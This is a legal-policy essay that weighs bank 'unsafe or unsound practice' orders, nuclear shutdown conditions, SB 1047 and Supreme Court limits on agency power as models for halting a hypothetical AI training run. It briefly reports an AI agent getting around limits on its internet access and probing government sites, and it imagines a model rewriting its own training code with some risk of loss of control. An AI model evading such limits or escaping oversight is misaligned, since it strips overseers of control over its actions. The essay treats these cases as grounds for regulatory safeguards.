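Bank regulators can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", which covers imprudent conduct even if it breaks no specific rule. This ground is much looser than the limits in a reactor's license, which an inspector can measure. A computing agency would have few agreed measurements, so whoever drafts its powers may well want a similar phrase. However, courts still disagree about what the banking phrase means after sixty years of use.

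Before 1966, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations, had two main remedies for bad management. It could expel an association from the federal system or take it over, and both were too drastic for most cases. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-695* (1966) added the cease-and-desist order as a less drastic remedy. The current version is in section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code.

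### The ordinary order and the temporary order

Under subsection (b), the regulator starts an ordinary case by serving a notice of charges, which states the facts and sets a hearing for 30 to 60 days later. The regulator can act if it believes a bank has engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice or broken a law, or has reasonable cause to believe the bank is about to. If the hearing confirms the charges, the regulator can order the bank to stop the practice and correct the results. It can also require the bank to limit its growth, sell a loan, cancel a contract or hire qualified managers, according to the text in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*.

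Unless the bank consents, the order takes effect 30 days after service. The regulator has up to 90 days to decide after telling the parties that the case is ready for decision. A case could therefore take 180 days even without avoidable delay. At Tarn Valley, a notice served on day 41 could lead to an order that took effect on day 221, more than four months after the training run ended.

The temporary order in subsection (c) fills this gap. The regulator must have served a notice of charges and must determine that the conduct is likely, before the ordinary case ends, to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets or earnings, weaken the bank's condition, or otherwise prejudice depositors' interests. Likely insolvency is hard to show, but a regulator could argue that almost any bad practice weakens a bank.

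A temporary order binds the bank as soon as it is served. Unless a court intervenes, it lasts until the regulator dismisses the charges or a permanent order replaces it. The order has no fixed expiry date, so the regulator can prolong it by moving slowly on the underlying case. A computing law that copied this clause would need to add a time limit.

Subsection (c) also contains a less familiar power that may suit computing better. The regulator can use it when a bank's records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the regulator cannot work out the bank's financial condition, or the purpose of an important transaction, through normal supervision. If the notice of charges gives specific facts showing this, the regulator can immediately order the bank to stop the activity that made the records unreliable, or to restore them. It does not have to show that insolvency or any other loss is likely.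 The order lasts until the regulator finds the records accurate or the case ends, whichever comes first.

Suppose the developer at Tarn Valley could not say what had run on 20,000 of the North cluster's chips during the previous week. With a similar power, an agency could stop work on those chips until the developer had reconstructed the logs. The agency would not have to prove that the unidentified work was dangerous, and the developer would know exactly how to end the halt.

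### Ten days to find a judge

A bank that receives a temporary order has ten days to ask a federal district court, either the one near its home office or the one in Washington, to set aside, limit or suspend the order. The bank therefore reaches a judge sooner than a nuclear licensee, which must first go to the NRC's own presiding officer. If the bank disobeys the order, the regulator can go to a district court, which must enforce the order if it finds disobedience.

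Section 1818(i) bars almost every other court challenge. Except as the section itself provides, "no court shall have jurisdiction" to interfere with a regulator's notice or order. The Fifth Circuit quoted the provision in *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System of U.S.*, which later went to the Supreme Court.

In October 1988 the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors charged MCorp, a Texas company that owned banks, with failing to act as a source of financial strength for them. The Board also issued three temporary orders. Two barred MCorp from paying dividends or running down its nonbank assets without approval, and the third required it to use all its assets to support any of its banks that needed capital. MCorp later filed for bankruptcy and persuaded a trial judge to halt the Board's proceedings.

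In *Board of Governors v. MCorp* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a district court had no power to halt the Board's proceedings against MCorp, a bankrupt bank holding company. The Court recognized only three ways for such a case to reach a judge. A company can challenge a temporary order within ten days or petition a court of appeals after a final order, and the regulator can go to court to enforce an order. MCorp argued that the Board had exceeded its authority, but the Court answered that MCorp could raise that argument after a final order. Bankruptcy didn't protect MCorp either, because the automatic pause on most legal proceedings has an exception for regulators.

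The Court expressed no opinion on the temporary orders. According to the notes in FindLaw's copy of the opinion, MCorp had challenged them on time in another court, which put the case on hold until the main dispute was over. About three years after the Board issued the orders, MCorp still had no ruling on them. MCorp caused part of that delay by litigating in two courts, but section 1818 also sets no deadline for the judge to rule, only one for the bank to file. At $4.8 million a day, the developer at Tarn Valley would need a deadline for the ruling as well as for the filing.

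### A suspended banker in Iowa

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how long a suspended bank officer can be made to wait for a hearing and decision. A federal grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, then suspended him without first holding a hearing. Section 1818(g) let him request a hearing, which the agency had to schedule within 30 days of the request. The agency had 60 days after the hearing to announce a decision.

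Mallen argued that ninety days was too long, and a trial court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It weighed the harm the delay would do to him, the government's reasons for the delay, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. An independent grand jury had already found probable cause that he had committed a serious crime, so the suspension was not baseless. The public also had an interest in a careful decision. The Court warned, however, that an unjustified delay would be unconstitutional if it lasted long enough.

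An agency halting the North cluster for ninety days without a ruling could cite *Mallen*, but its case would be weaker. The halt would cost the developer $432 million in rent and outlast the 49 days left in the run, and nobody outside the agency would have reviewed the evidence. Congress could add a check like the grand jury's by having a judge read the agency's sworn statement privately on the day of the order. The developer would still not have been heard, but a later court would have more reason to tolerate a short wait.

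### John Horne's memorandum

Section 1818 does not define "unsafe or unsound practice". The usual definition comes from a memorandum that John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. It covers any action, or lack of action, that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and could, if continued, result in "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the insurance funds. Horne's examples included excessive dividends, careless control of expenses, too much advertising, and lending without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

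Some members of Congress thought the phrase gave regulators unlimited power. Wright Patman, who sponsored the House bill, assured them that it was precise enough and that the new powers related "strictly to the insurance risk". When a regulator relies on Horne's word "possible" to act early, a bank can cite Patman's word "strictly" to resist.

The leading case involved Gulf Federal, a savings association in Louisiana. Between 1969 and 1973, its loan contracts called for interest based on a 365-day year, but it calculated each day's interest as though the year had 360 days. This raised a rate of 8 percent to about 8.11 percent, or an extra $33 a year on a $30,000 balance. The contracts also stated the exact monthly payment, which Gulf Federal had calculated using the 360-day year. Only one of the more than 400 borrowers noticed the discrepancy. The Board ordered Gulf Federal to use the 365-day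 year and refund the difference.

Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board*, Clark (1981) reversed the order. He wrote that an unsafe or unsound practice must have a "reasonably direct effect on an association's financial soundness". He reasoned that the refunds would be a minor loss at worst, and that the Board's order would make that loss certain. The Board had also argued that the public might lose confidence in Gulf Federal. Clark distinguished this from the panics of the 1930s, when depositors feared that banks could not pay them. He warned that letting the Board act whenever customers might think a contract unfair would result in "open-ended supervision".

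The Third Circuit took a similar approach in *In re Seidman* (1994), which concerned the chairman of a New Jersey savings association. The court required an imprudent act that placed an abnormal risk of financial loss or damage on the institution. The regulator had not shown that a loan in which Seidman had a conflict of interest created such a risk. But the court accepted that trying to get a witness to withhold information from investigators was an unsafe practice, because a regulator cannot protect a bank if it cannot learn the facts. In *Johnson v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1996), the D.C. Circuit referred to practices that threaten an institution's financial integrity.

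Other courts have given regulators more room. The Eighth Circuit said in 1978 that the phrase covered conduct contrary to accepted banking standards that "might" result in abnormal risk or loss. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also kept to Horne's wording. In a 2014 enforcement decision, it called that wording the authoritative definition and said the other federal banking agencies shared its interpretation. The same imprudent loan could therefore justify an order in one part of the country and not in another. A bank could sometimes choose the court whose test was harder for its regulator to meet, since it can challenge a final order in either the D.C. Circuit or its home circuit.

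### From "possible" harm to "likely" harm

The OCC and the FDIC proposed their own definition in October 2025 and finalized it on August 27, 2026, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1, with an effective date of November 2.

The new definition keeps Horne's first element, a departure from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, but narrows the second. The practice must either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if continued, to materially harm it or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The final version defines harm to financial condition as losses or other negative effects on a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A bad reputation is not enough unless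 it affects one of these.

The OCC and FDIC rule contains the first binding regulatory definition of “unsafe or unsound practices”, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The American Action Forum, a think tank, presented the rule as a response to examiners who had overextended their discretion to matters with little bearing on a bank's health.

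The agencies received 36 comments. Several critics objected that intervention would often come too late if a regulator had to wait until serious harm was likely. Others pointed out that Horne had written of "possible consequences", and others argued that the new test would miss improbable but very large dangers. The agencies answered that "likely" meant more than speculative or merely possible. They refused to equate it with "more likely than not" and set no percentage or time limit.

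The agencies also pointed to a weaker tool called a matter requiring attention, a written finding that a bank's board must see and correct. Examiners can issue one if material harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions. The agencies think this tool would have been enough to address Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022, the year before it failed. But under the new rule, failing to correct such a matter is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so the early warning has less force than the agencies implied.

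Sufranski raised a different objection, arguing in a comment letter that the phrase covers risks to the wider economy even when the bank itself is in no danger. The agencies treated systemic risk as a separate subject. That is at least arguable for banks, since Congress gave other powers to other bodies, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI law because the people most at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outside the company that trains it.

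The proposal would have applied the new test to individual bankers as well as banks. Critics pointed out that a reckless loan officer at a very large bank could hardly ever do the bank material harm, and could then repeat the conduct at a smaller one. The agencies limited the final rule to institutions, and the older standards still apply to individuals. A computing law that measured harm relative to a company's size would similarly give the largest developers the most freedom to be careless.

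The OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year, mostly because examiners will give them fewer findings to correct. It admits that the narrower standard for those findings could delay the discovery of some risks, though it considers this unlikely. It is too early to test that prediction against experience.

### A draft for Tarn Valley

Congress could adapt Horne's words to a licensed compute facility along these lines:

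> An unsafe computing practice is an act or omission in operating a licensed compute facility that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if continued, would create an abnormal risk of death, serious injury or major damage outside the facility.

The main change is who suffers the harm. Horne was concerned with harm to the bank, its shareholders and the insurance funds. But the developer might remain solvent even if thieves copied a model from Tarn Valley and used it to attack a city's water supply. The draft therefore ignores the developer's finances and relies on a list of physical harms where Clark relied on financial soundness.

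"Generally accepted standards" would be harder to define for AI, because developers have only a few years' experience of training very large models, while bankers have learned from centuries of bank failures. A starting list might require the operator to restrict who can copy a model's weights, record which jobs run on which chips, keep tests of a model's hacking skill off the public internet, and have someone on duty at all hours who can stop a job. An agency could add items from published technical standards and from what most developers of comparable models do.

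A developer's own safety promises should count as evidence of what engineers consider prudent, but they should not become the legal standard for that developer. If an agency could halt a run because the developer had broken a promise that its competitors never made, cautious developers would have good reason to promise less.

The banking agencies also kept the right to find a widespread practice imprudent. They refused to publish a list of accepted standards or create a safe harbor for banks that follow one, but they agreed that a bank need not adopt every best practice. A computing agency has less history to draw on, so it should publish such a list and explain each addition. Otherwise a night manager would have to guess what an inspector considers prudent.

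The most natural way to identify "abnormal risk" is to compare the risk with that of the same work done with the usual precautions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of somebody stealing the model each month is one in a thousand with those precautions and one in fifty without them. That twentyfold increase would be abnormal on any sensible reading. But this comparison measures each developer against the others, so if all frontier training were equally dangerous, none of it would be abnormal, and Congress would need a different trigger to stop it.

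### An open storage room and a self-editing model

Suppose that on day 41 an inspector finds the operator has turned off the access controls on the North cluster's checkpoint storage because they were slowing the run. Any contractor can now copy the model, which tests have already shown can help plan attacks on water systems. The logs show that an unknown account downloaded half a checkpoint the previous night. The operator refuses to turn the controls back on until the run ends.

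This is a clear case because restricting access to a valuable model is about as widely accepted as any precaution in the field, and somebody appears to be stealing the model already. The facts would probably satisfy even a test of likely harm. The banking agencies give a comparable example in the Federal Register, where unsupported operating systems and poor software patching may qualify as unsafe, depending on how severe and likely the harm is and what other controls the bank has. An agency could order the operator to block outgoing transfers at once and restore the controls. It would need to stop the training only if the operator could not secure the storage while the run continued.

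In the doubtful case, the developer lets the model rewrite parts of the code that trains it, and an engineer reviews one change in twenty. Two of the five other leading developers do the same, and three have a person approve every change. Nothing has gone wrong. One outside expert estimates a one percent chance that people lose control of the model during this run, and the developer's own experts put the chance near zero.

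An immediate order should fail here. The six developers are evenly divided, so there is no accepted standard that this one could have broken. Horne's phrase "possible consequences" would help the agency with the second element, but he also required imprudence. The 2026 bank test would help even less, because a one percent chance is hard to describe as likely.

That result is uncomfortable, because a one percent chance of a catastrophe may be reason enough to stop. But then the agency is claiming that nobody should train a model this way, including the two competitors that do. It should make that claim in a rule for all six, or act under an emergency power triggered by the size of the danger. The case would be different if the developer had falsely told the agency that a person approved every change. *Seidman* suggests that an attempt to mislead investigators can itself be an unsafe practice,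 and the agency could prove the statement false without establishing what the model might do.

### Discretion and dislike

The argument for a flexible standard is that regulators cannot list every dangerous practice in advance. A federal appeals court said in 1978 that Congress had left the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe banking practices to the agencies' expertise. One critic of the 2026 rule told the agencies that regulations had failed to keep up with changes in banking before the 2008 financial crisis. AI development changes faster than banking did, so a list that Congress wrote this year could easily omit the practice that causes the first serious accident.

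Opponents answer that a supervisor with a vague standard can punish whatever he dislikes. *Gulf Federal* is a good example. The Board accepted that charging interest on a 360-day year was legitimate, yet it used a power meant to keep savings associations financially sound to police a contract. Some supporters of the 2026 rule had a more political concern, debanking, in which banks close the accounts of lawful but unpopular customers. One commenter expected tighter limits on examiners to help prevent it. Similarly, an official who disliked a chatbot's political opinions could describe them as a threat to public confidence in AI.

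Section 1818 adds to the problem by letting regulators rely on their own ratings. If an examiner rates a bank's management less than satisfactory and the bank does not correct the deficiency, the regulator may treat this as an unsafe or unsound practice. The bank can dispute the charge at a hearing, but much of the evidence will be the regulator's opinion of the bank's managers, so a law on AI computing facilities should not include a similar provision.

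The flexible standard is easier to defend for an ordinary order, because the developer can contest both the practice and the risk before anything stops. For an immediate order, the agency should also have to swear to specific facts showing that the harm could occur before the hearing. Requiring one of the physical harms in the draft would rule out an order based on a chatbot's opinions or the fairness of the developer's contracts.

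An official could enforce even a sound rule only against companies he dislikes, however it is worded. Two developers might each leave a storage room open, and the agency might order one to stop work and send the other a warning letter. Publishing every order and warning, with security details removed, would at least let the first developer show a judge that the second was treated more leniently. A bank often can't make this comparison because examiners' findings are generally confidential.

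## 1968 to 2026: shutdown duties written into a license

A bank regulator has to decide that a practice is unsafe before ordering a bank to stop it. In a reactor license, the owner and the regulator settle many such questions in advance. If the plant goes outside the limits in its license, the operators must shut it down, in many cases only if they can't fix the problem within a set time. Nobody has to issue an order, and the shutdown may already be under way when the regulator hears of it.

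Nuclear engineers call these limits technical specifications. The federal rule on them, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from December 1968. Under the current version in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a company applying for a license derives the specifications from its safety analysis and proposes them with a summary of its reasons. The NRC can add others. Before the plant starts, therefore, the company has already accepted the duty to stop, which makes it hard to object later that there was no hearing.

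### Safety limits and repair clocks

A safety limit protects a physical barrier that keeps radioactive material in. If the plant exceeds one, the operators must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and look for the cause, and they can't restart until the Commission authorizes it. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a 2021 template for one common type of reactor, gives a sample limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch for cooling-system pressure. If the pressure exceeds that limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to bring it down and stop the chain reaction. Automatic devices should act before the pressure gets that high.

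A limiting condition for operation is less drastic. It sets the lowest level of equipment performance needed for safe operation, and operators who can't meet it must shut down or follow a remedy that the license permits. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that these conditions generally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that a single failure cannot disable it. If one of two pumps breaks, the plant has no spare, but the operators can reasonably have some time to repair the broken one because the other can still cool the reactor.

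The template sets many of these repair deadlines. If one control rod is out of line with its group, the operators have an hour to confirm that they can still shut the reactor down with enough margin, or to start restoring that margin. They have two hours to cut power to 75 percent, and five days to re-evaluate the safety analysis. If they miss a deadline, they have six hours to stop the chain reaction. Once they have fixed the rod, they can return to normal operation without asking the Commission.

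Operators can extend the interval between most routine tests by a quarter. If they discover that they missed a test, they have 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to carry it out, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If they still haven't done the test by then, they must treat the equipment as failing.

### Thirty-seven hours to cold shutdown

No list can cover every combination of failures. Specification 3.0.3 in the template applies when the operators have missed a repair deadline, or when the license has no remedy for what has gone wrong. Suppose they discover such a problem at 8 a.m. on Monday. The deadlines are:

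- **9 a.m. Monday (1 hour):** begin the shutdown.
- **3 p.m. Monday (7 hours):** reach hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped and the cooling system still hot.
- **9 p.m. Monday (13 hours):** reach hot shutdown, at a lower temperature.
- **9 p.m. Tuesday (37 hours):** reach cold shutdown.

All four deadlines run from 8 a.m., so a crew that reaches hot standby by 10 a.m. still has until 9 p.m. to reach the next stage. If the crew fixes the problem on Monday evening, it can abandon the sequence.

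The pace is slow partly because shutting down has its own risks. The NRC considers steady full power and cold shutdown the two safest conditions, and the transitions between them riskier. After a risk analysis in 2000, an industry group proposed that many repairs should require only hot shutdown, according to the Technical Specification Task Force's *Change in Technical Specifications End States (CE NPSD-1186)*.

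### When operators may keep going

A fixed rule can be wrong in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), reproduced by eCFR, operators can depart from the license if they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate way to do so within its terms. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. This leaves the decision with someone in the control room, because a call to Washington could take too long. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the Commission voted 5–0 in July 1982 to propose the rule.

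The NRC can also choose not to enforce a shutdown. It called this practice a temporary waiver of compliance before writing it into its enforcement policy in March 1993. By May 1994 the NRC had found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently, and it set up a review team.

NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the current procedure. Suppose a pump fails, the time allowed for repairing it ends tomorrow, and the replacement part will take three days to arrive. The owner calls the NRC, preferably on a recorded line. The owner must show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem, that there is no time to amend the license, and that it has taken steps to offset the added risk. A regional administrator decides, with the agreement of headquarters.

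The time allowed for repairs keeps running during the call, and if the NRC hasn't agreed by the deadline, the operators must start shutting down. The agency will not let a plant operate beyond a safety limit, and it expects special justification for more than five days of discretion. Even if it agrees, it normally takes enforcement action over any violations that caused the problem.

Part of the test is arithmetic. The owner can show that the added risk is small enough by calculating:

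*added probability of core damage = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × length of the extension in years*

The result must be no more than 5 in 10 million. Suppose the normal rate is 2 in 100,000 per year and the fault raises it to 5 in 100,000. Five extra days would add about 4.1 in 10 million, which is within the limit, but seven would add about 5.8 in 10 million, which exceeds it. An owner can also make a qualitative case.

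An AI agency could copy the phone call and the running clock, but not the calculation, because nobody has a credible estimate of the yearly rate of disasters from training runs, with or without a broken safeguard. The agency should therefore grant extra time only if the developer replaces the broken safeguard with another, such as having engineers check every job by hand.

### Three draft conditions for Tarn Valley

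No law imposes conditions like these on an AI facility. The drafts below apply the nuclear model to the North cluster, using illustrative numbers.

| | Activity logging | Overdue safety test | Model leaving the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | At least 99% of chips report their jobs to a log the developer cannot edit | No more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations since the last test for dangerous abilities | No more than 10 gigabytes a day from checkpoint storage to unapproved addresses |
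| **Clock** | One hour to repair, then one hour to pause the run | 24 hours to finish the test, then one hour to pause | No time for repair: cut outside links in five minutes and pause within an hour |
| **Safe state** | Run paused, checkpoint encrypted, outside links closed | Training paused, with testers still able to run the model on isolated chips | Run paused, storage offline, logs preserved |
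| **Restart** | Operator restarts after 30 minutes of complete logs and explains the gap within three days | Outside evaluator confirms the test is complete; the agency must approve if the result exceeds the licensed level | Agency must approve |

The logging condition works like the rule for a broken pump. A gap in the log hurts nobody, but during the gap an inspector can't tell what the chips are doing. The condition also needs a limit on the total length of gaps, perhaps four hours in any thirty days. Otherwise the developer could repeatedly let logging fail for 55 minutes and restore it for five, restarting the clock each time.

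The testing condition is based on operations rather than days because a developer could add chips and do more training in the same number of days. At a third of its theoretical maximum speed, the North cluster performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a test would be due roughly every ten days.

The transfer condition is modeled on a safety limit, and an automatic block at one gigabyte a day should stop transfers before they reach that limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. The ten-gigabyte limit is half a percent of that, and a thief who stayed under the automatic block would need more than five years to copy the whole model.

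All three conditions leave the other clusters running. The 1968 rule also allows a partial shutdown, letting the operator of a fuel reprocessing plant stop only the affected part of the process. It makes an exception to the shutdown duty when stopping would reduce safety. A condition for the South cluster would need something similar, such as switching the hospital to an older model instead of cutting it off.

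### The switch California almost required

The closest AI text is SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer's written safety protocol would also have had to state the conditions for a full shutdown, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

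The bill would also have required cluster operators to verify who their customers were and to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. At Tarn Valley, both the developer and the cloud operator would have needed a working means of shutdown, so the operator could have stopped the North cluster even if the developer refused.

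SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own shutdown conditions. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law, but no regulator would have approved the measurements, deadlines or restart rules beforehand. A cautious developer might have promised to stop when a log failed, and a less cautious one only when a catastrophe was imminent. The bill's main contribution to a future license is the shutdown equipment it would have required, since a site that takes a day to stop cannot meet a one-hour deadline.

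### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

Some developers made similar promises voluntarily. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed that pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Putting the same duty in every developer's license makes sense because a company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. However, a US license would not bind a competitor abroad.

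In August 2026, without being ordered to, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Whether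 it had resumed by December is unverified.

Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, six months after dropping its pledge, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So a company without a pledge may still pause. These pauses also weaken the argument that frontier training is impossible to interrupt. But OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence, which outsiders can't measure, and no regulator had to agree before work resumed.

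### Fast, predictable and sometimes wrong

A written condition takes effect much faster than an order. The NRC took a week to close Peach Bottom after receiving the report of sleeping operators, whereas under the logging draft, the North cluster would pause within two hours. A written condition is also more predictable, because the operator can buy a backup logging system and train the night shift to use it, and the developer knows before the run begins what it must do to restart.

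At the rent assumed earlier, three false trips that each paused the run for three hours would cost $1.8 million, or only about 0.4 percent of the North cluster's rent for the ninety-day run. A worse danger is that staff who see too many false alarms will raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off.

Gaming is harder to prevent because operators must act on a breach only once they discover it, so a company that avoids looking can keep running. Davis-Besse's license forbade leaks through the reactor's pressure boundary, but the plant ran for years with a leak its staff had not identified. A developer could keep complete logs with false job names, or choose a test that its model will pass. An independent log and an outside evaluator would help, but the agency would still need inspectors who look for things the license does not require operators to measure.

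Limits can also become outdated. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies suggest alternatives to fixed numerical criteria, because many of those criteria reflect what engineers knew when the agency wrote the rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency had earlier offered some plants seven days instead of 72 hours to repair one part of a containment spray system. Yet its newest reactor framework, Part 53, keeps the duty to shut down or follow a permitted remedy.

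AI limits would probably become outdated faster. Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Committee amendments would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but two or three years is a long wait in this field. Congress could require every license to include a measurement, a deadline, a safe state and a restart rule, and let the agency set the numbers. Each number could expire after a year unless the agency renewed it and published its reasons, but the old limit would stay in force until a new one replaced it.

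Some dangers can't be defined by a useful numerical limit, and the NRC has a slower rule for these. If it finds a plant's emergency preparedness inadequate and the owner doesn't correct the problem within four months, the Commission decides whether the plant must shut down. A computing agency could use a shorter version for weak security management or poor supervision, perhaps with a two-week deadline. If the problem remained at the deadline, an official would have to decide whether to shut the facility down.

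## 2021 to 2026: Supreme Court limits on agency power

Tarn Valley is unlicensed, so no license terms set out in advance when the North cluster must stop. An agency would have to stretch an older statute to halt the training run there. The developer would almost certainly sue, because restarting a week sooner would save it $33.6 million in rent for idle chips.

A licensee challenging a stop order would mainly argue that Congress never gave the agency this power. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has accepted that argument against a ban on evictions, a vaccine rule, a climate plan, the cancellation of student debt and a set of tariffs. In most of these cases it applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic or political significance. Adler (2024) sees a broader "delegation doctrine" emerging, in which courts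 first ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims.

### An eviction ban under a fumigation law

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting tenants who declared they could not pay because of the pandemic. It relied on a 1944 law that lets health officials make the regulations they judge necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The law gives examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, then adds "other measures".

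In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court's majority thought an eviction ban was too unlike the measures listed in the law, such as fumigation. Fumigation attacks the disease directly, while the ban would help only if some evicted tenants moved to another state while infected. The majority added that it would have been skeptical even if the wording were ambiguous, because it expects Congress to "speak clearly" when it grants so much power. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the Court used as a rough measure of the ban's economic effect. Officials had previously used the law for much narrower measures, such as a ban on selling small turtles that carried salmonella.

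Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the 1944 law behind the CDC's eviction ban also allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more. Congress had also cited that law when it extended the ban by a month. Both arguments were respectable, but an agency that wants to halt AI work should expect them to fail.

If the CDC used the 1944 law to stop the training run on the North cluster, claiming that the model could help someone build a pathogen, it would be relying on a longer causal chain than the one the Court rejected. The developer would have to finish the model, a user would have to get past its safeguards and make the pathogen, and the infection would then have to cross a state line.

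Winning the case might not help the developer much. A trial judge ruled against the eviction ban on May 5, 2021, but let it continue during the appeal. Apart from a few days in August, it stayed in force until the Supreme Court ended it on August 26, sixteen weeks after the ruling. A halt that began on day 41 and lasted that long would continue well past the end of the North cluster's training run.

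### Vaccines, power plants and tariffs

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used an emergency provision in its statute to order employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or regular testing. Opponents challenged the rule in every regional court of appeals, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. One appeals court quickly suspended the rule and another reinstated it.

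The Supreme Court suspended the rule again on January 13, 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*. It held that Congress had told OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, not "the hazards of daily life" that people also face at work, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022). The Court found it "telling" that OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health rule in its half century (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2022). An emergency provision may let an agency act faster, but it doesn't extend the agency's authority to new subjects. OSHA could act on faulty wiring at Tarn Valley, but it would struggle to justify an order based on harm the model might cause to people outside the workplace.

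*West Virginia v. EPA* followed in June 2022. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Under President Obama, the agency counted a shift from coal to cleaner sources as such a system. The Court held that the phrase did not give the agency power to move the whole country away from coal. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as "a shark in the water" for anyone hoping to regulate AI. An agency with authority to make data centers safer could face the same objection if it tried to decide how much AI training the country should do.

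In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how the doctrine applied to IEEPA, the emergency statute on foreign economic threats. President Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to tax imports from nearly every country. Six Justices held that those words do not include a power to impose tariffs.

They disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, quoting an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The lack of a majority on this point doesn't help the government much, because a majority had already rejected a similar argument in the 2023 student-debt case.

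Justice Kagan, writing for the other three, thought an ordinary reading was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the relevant provision, which combine into 99 possible actions. A tariff would be the only one that raises revenue.

Her reasoning weakens the case for a halt less than the case for a tariff, because the nine verbs include "prevent" and "prohibit." The main obstacle to halting the North cluster would still be the lack of a foreign interest in the property.

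### Stopping the North cluster under an old statute

Suppose Congress renews the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department relies on the Act's power to allocate facilities when it orders the North cluster to stop. The department fears that the finished model will help attackers break into water systems.

The government could argue that the case is too small for the major questions doctrine. It has stopped one cluster rather than a whole industry, and thirty days of lost rent would be $144 million, or about 0.3 percent of the rental aid in the eviction case. Lam (2024) reviewed the economic facts in major questions cases and describes them as contextual, so there is no obvious dollar figure below which the doctrine doesn't apply. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a critical article in the California Law Review, also calls the doctrine imprecise and argues that the Court should apply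 it restrictively.

The developer would answer that a court should consider the whole power the government is claiming. It would argue that if the Act allows this halt, the department could also stop every frontier training run in the country, or close a chemical plant because it disliked the product. The Court reasoned this way in the eviction case, where it asked whether the CDC could also order free internet service for people working from home.

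The developer could also borrow an argument from Mehra (2025), who thought President Biden's reporting requirement had stretched the Act and objected in *Executive Orders on AI* that his order addressed speculative threats that had yet to materialize. This argument would be weaker against a halt backed by evidence that an attack was already being planned, but it would apply to most of the dangers people expect from a model still in training.

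The developer would probably win, because six Justices might demand clear authorization for a domestic halt: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. The last three dissented in the tariff case, but they had joined earlier major questions decisions, and Kavanaugh's exception was for foreign affairs.

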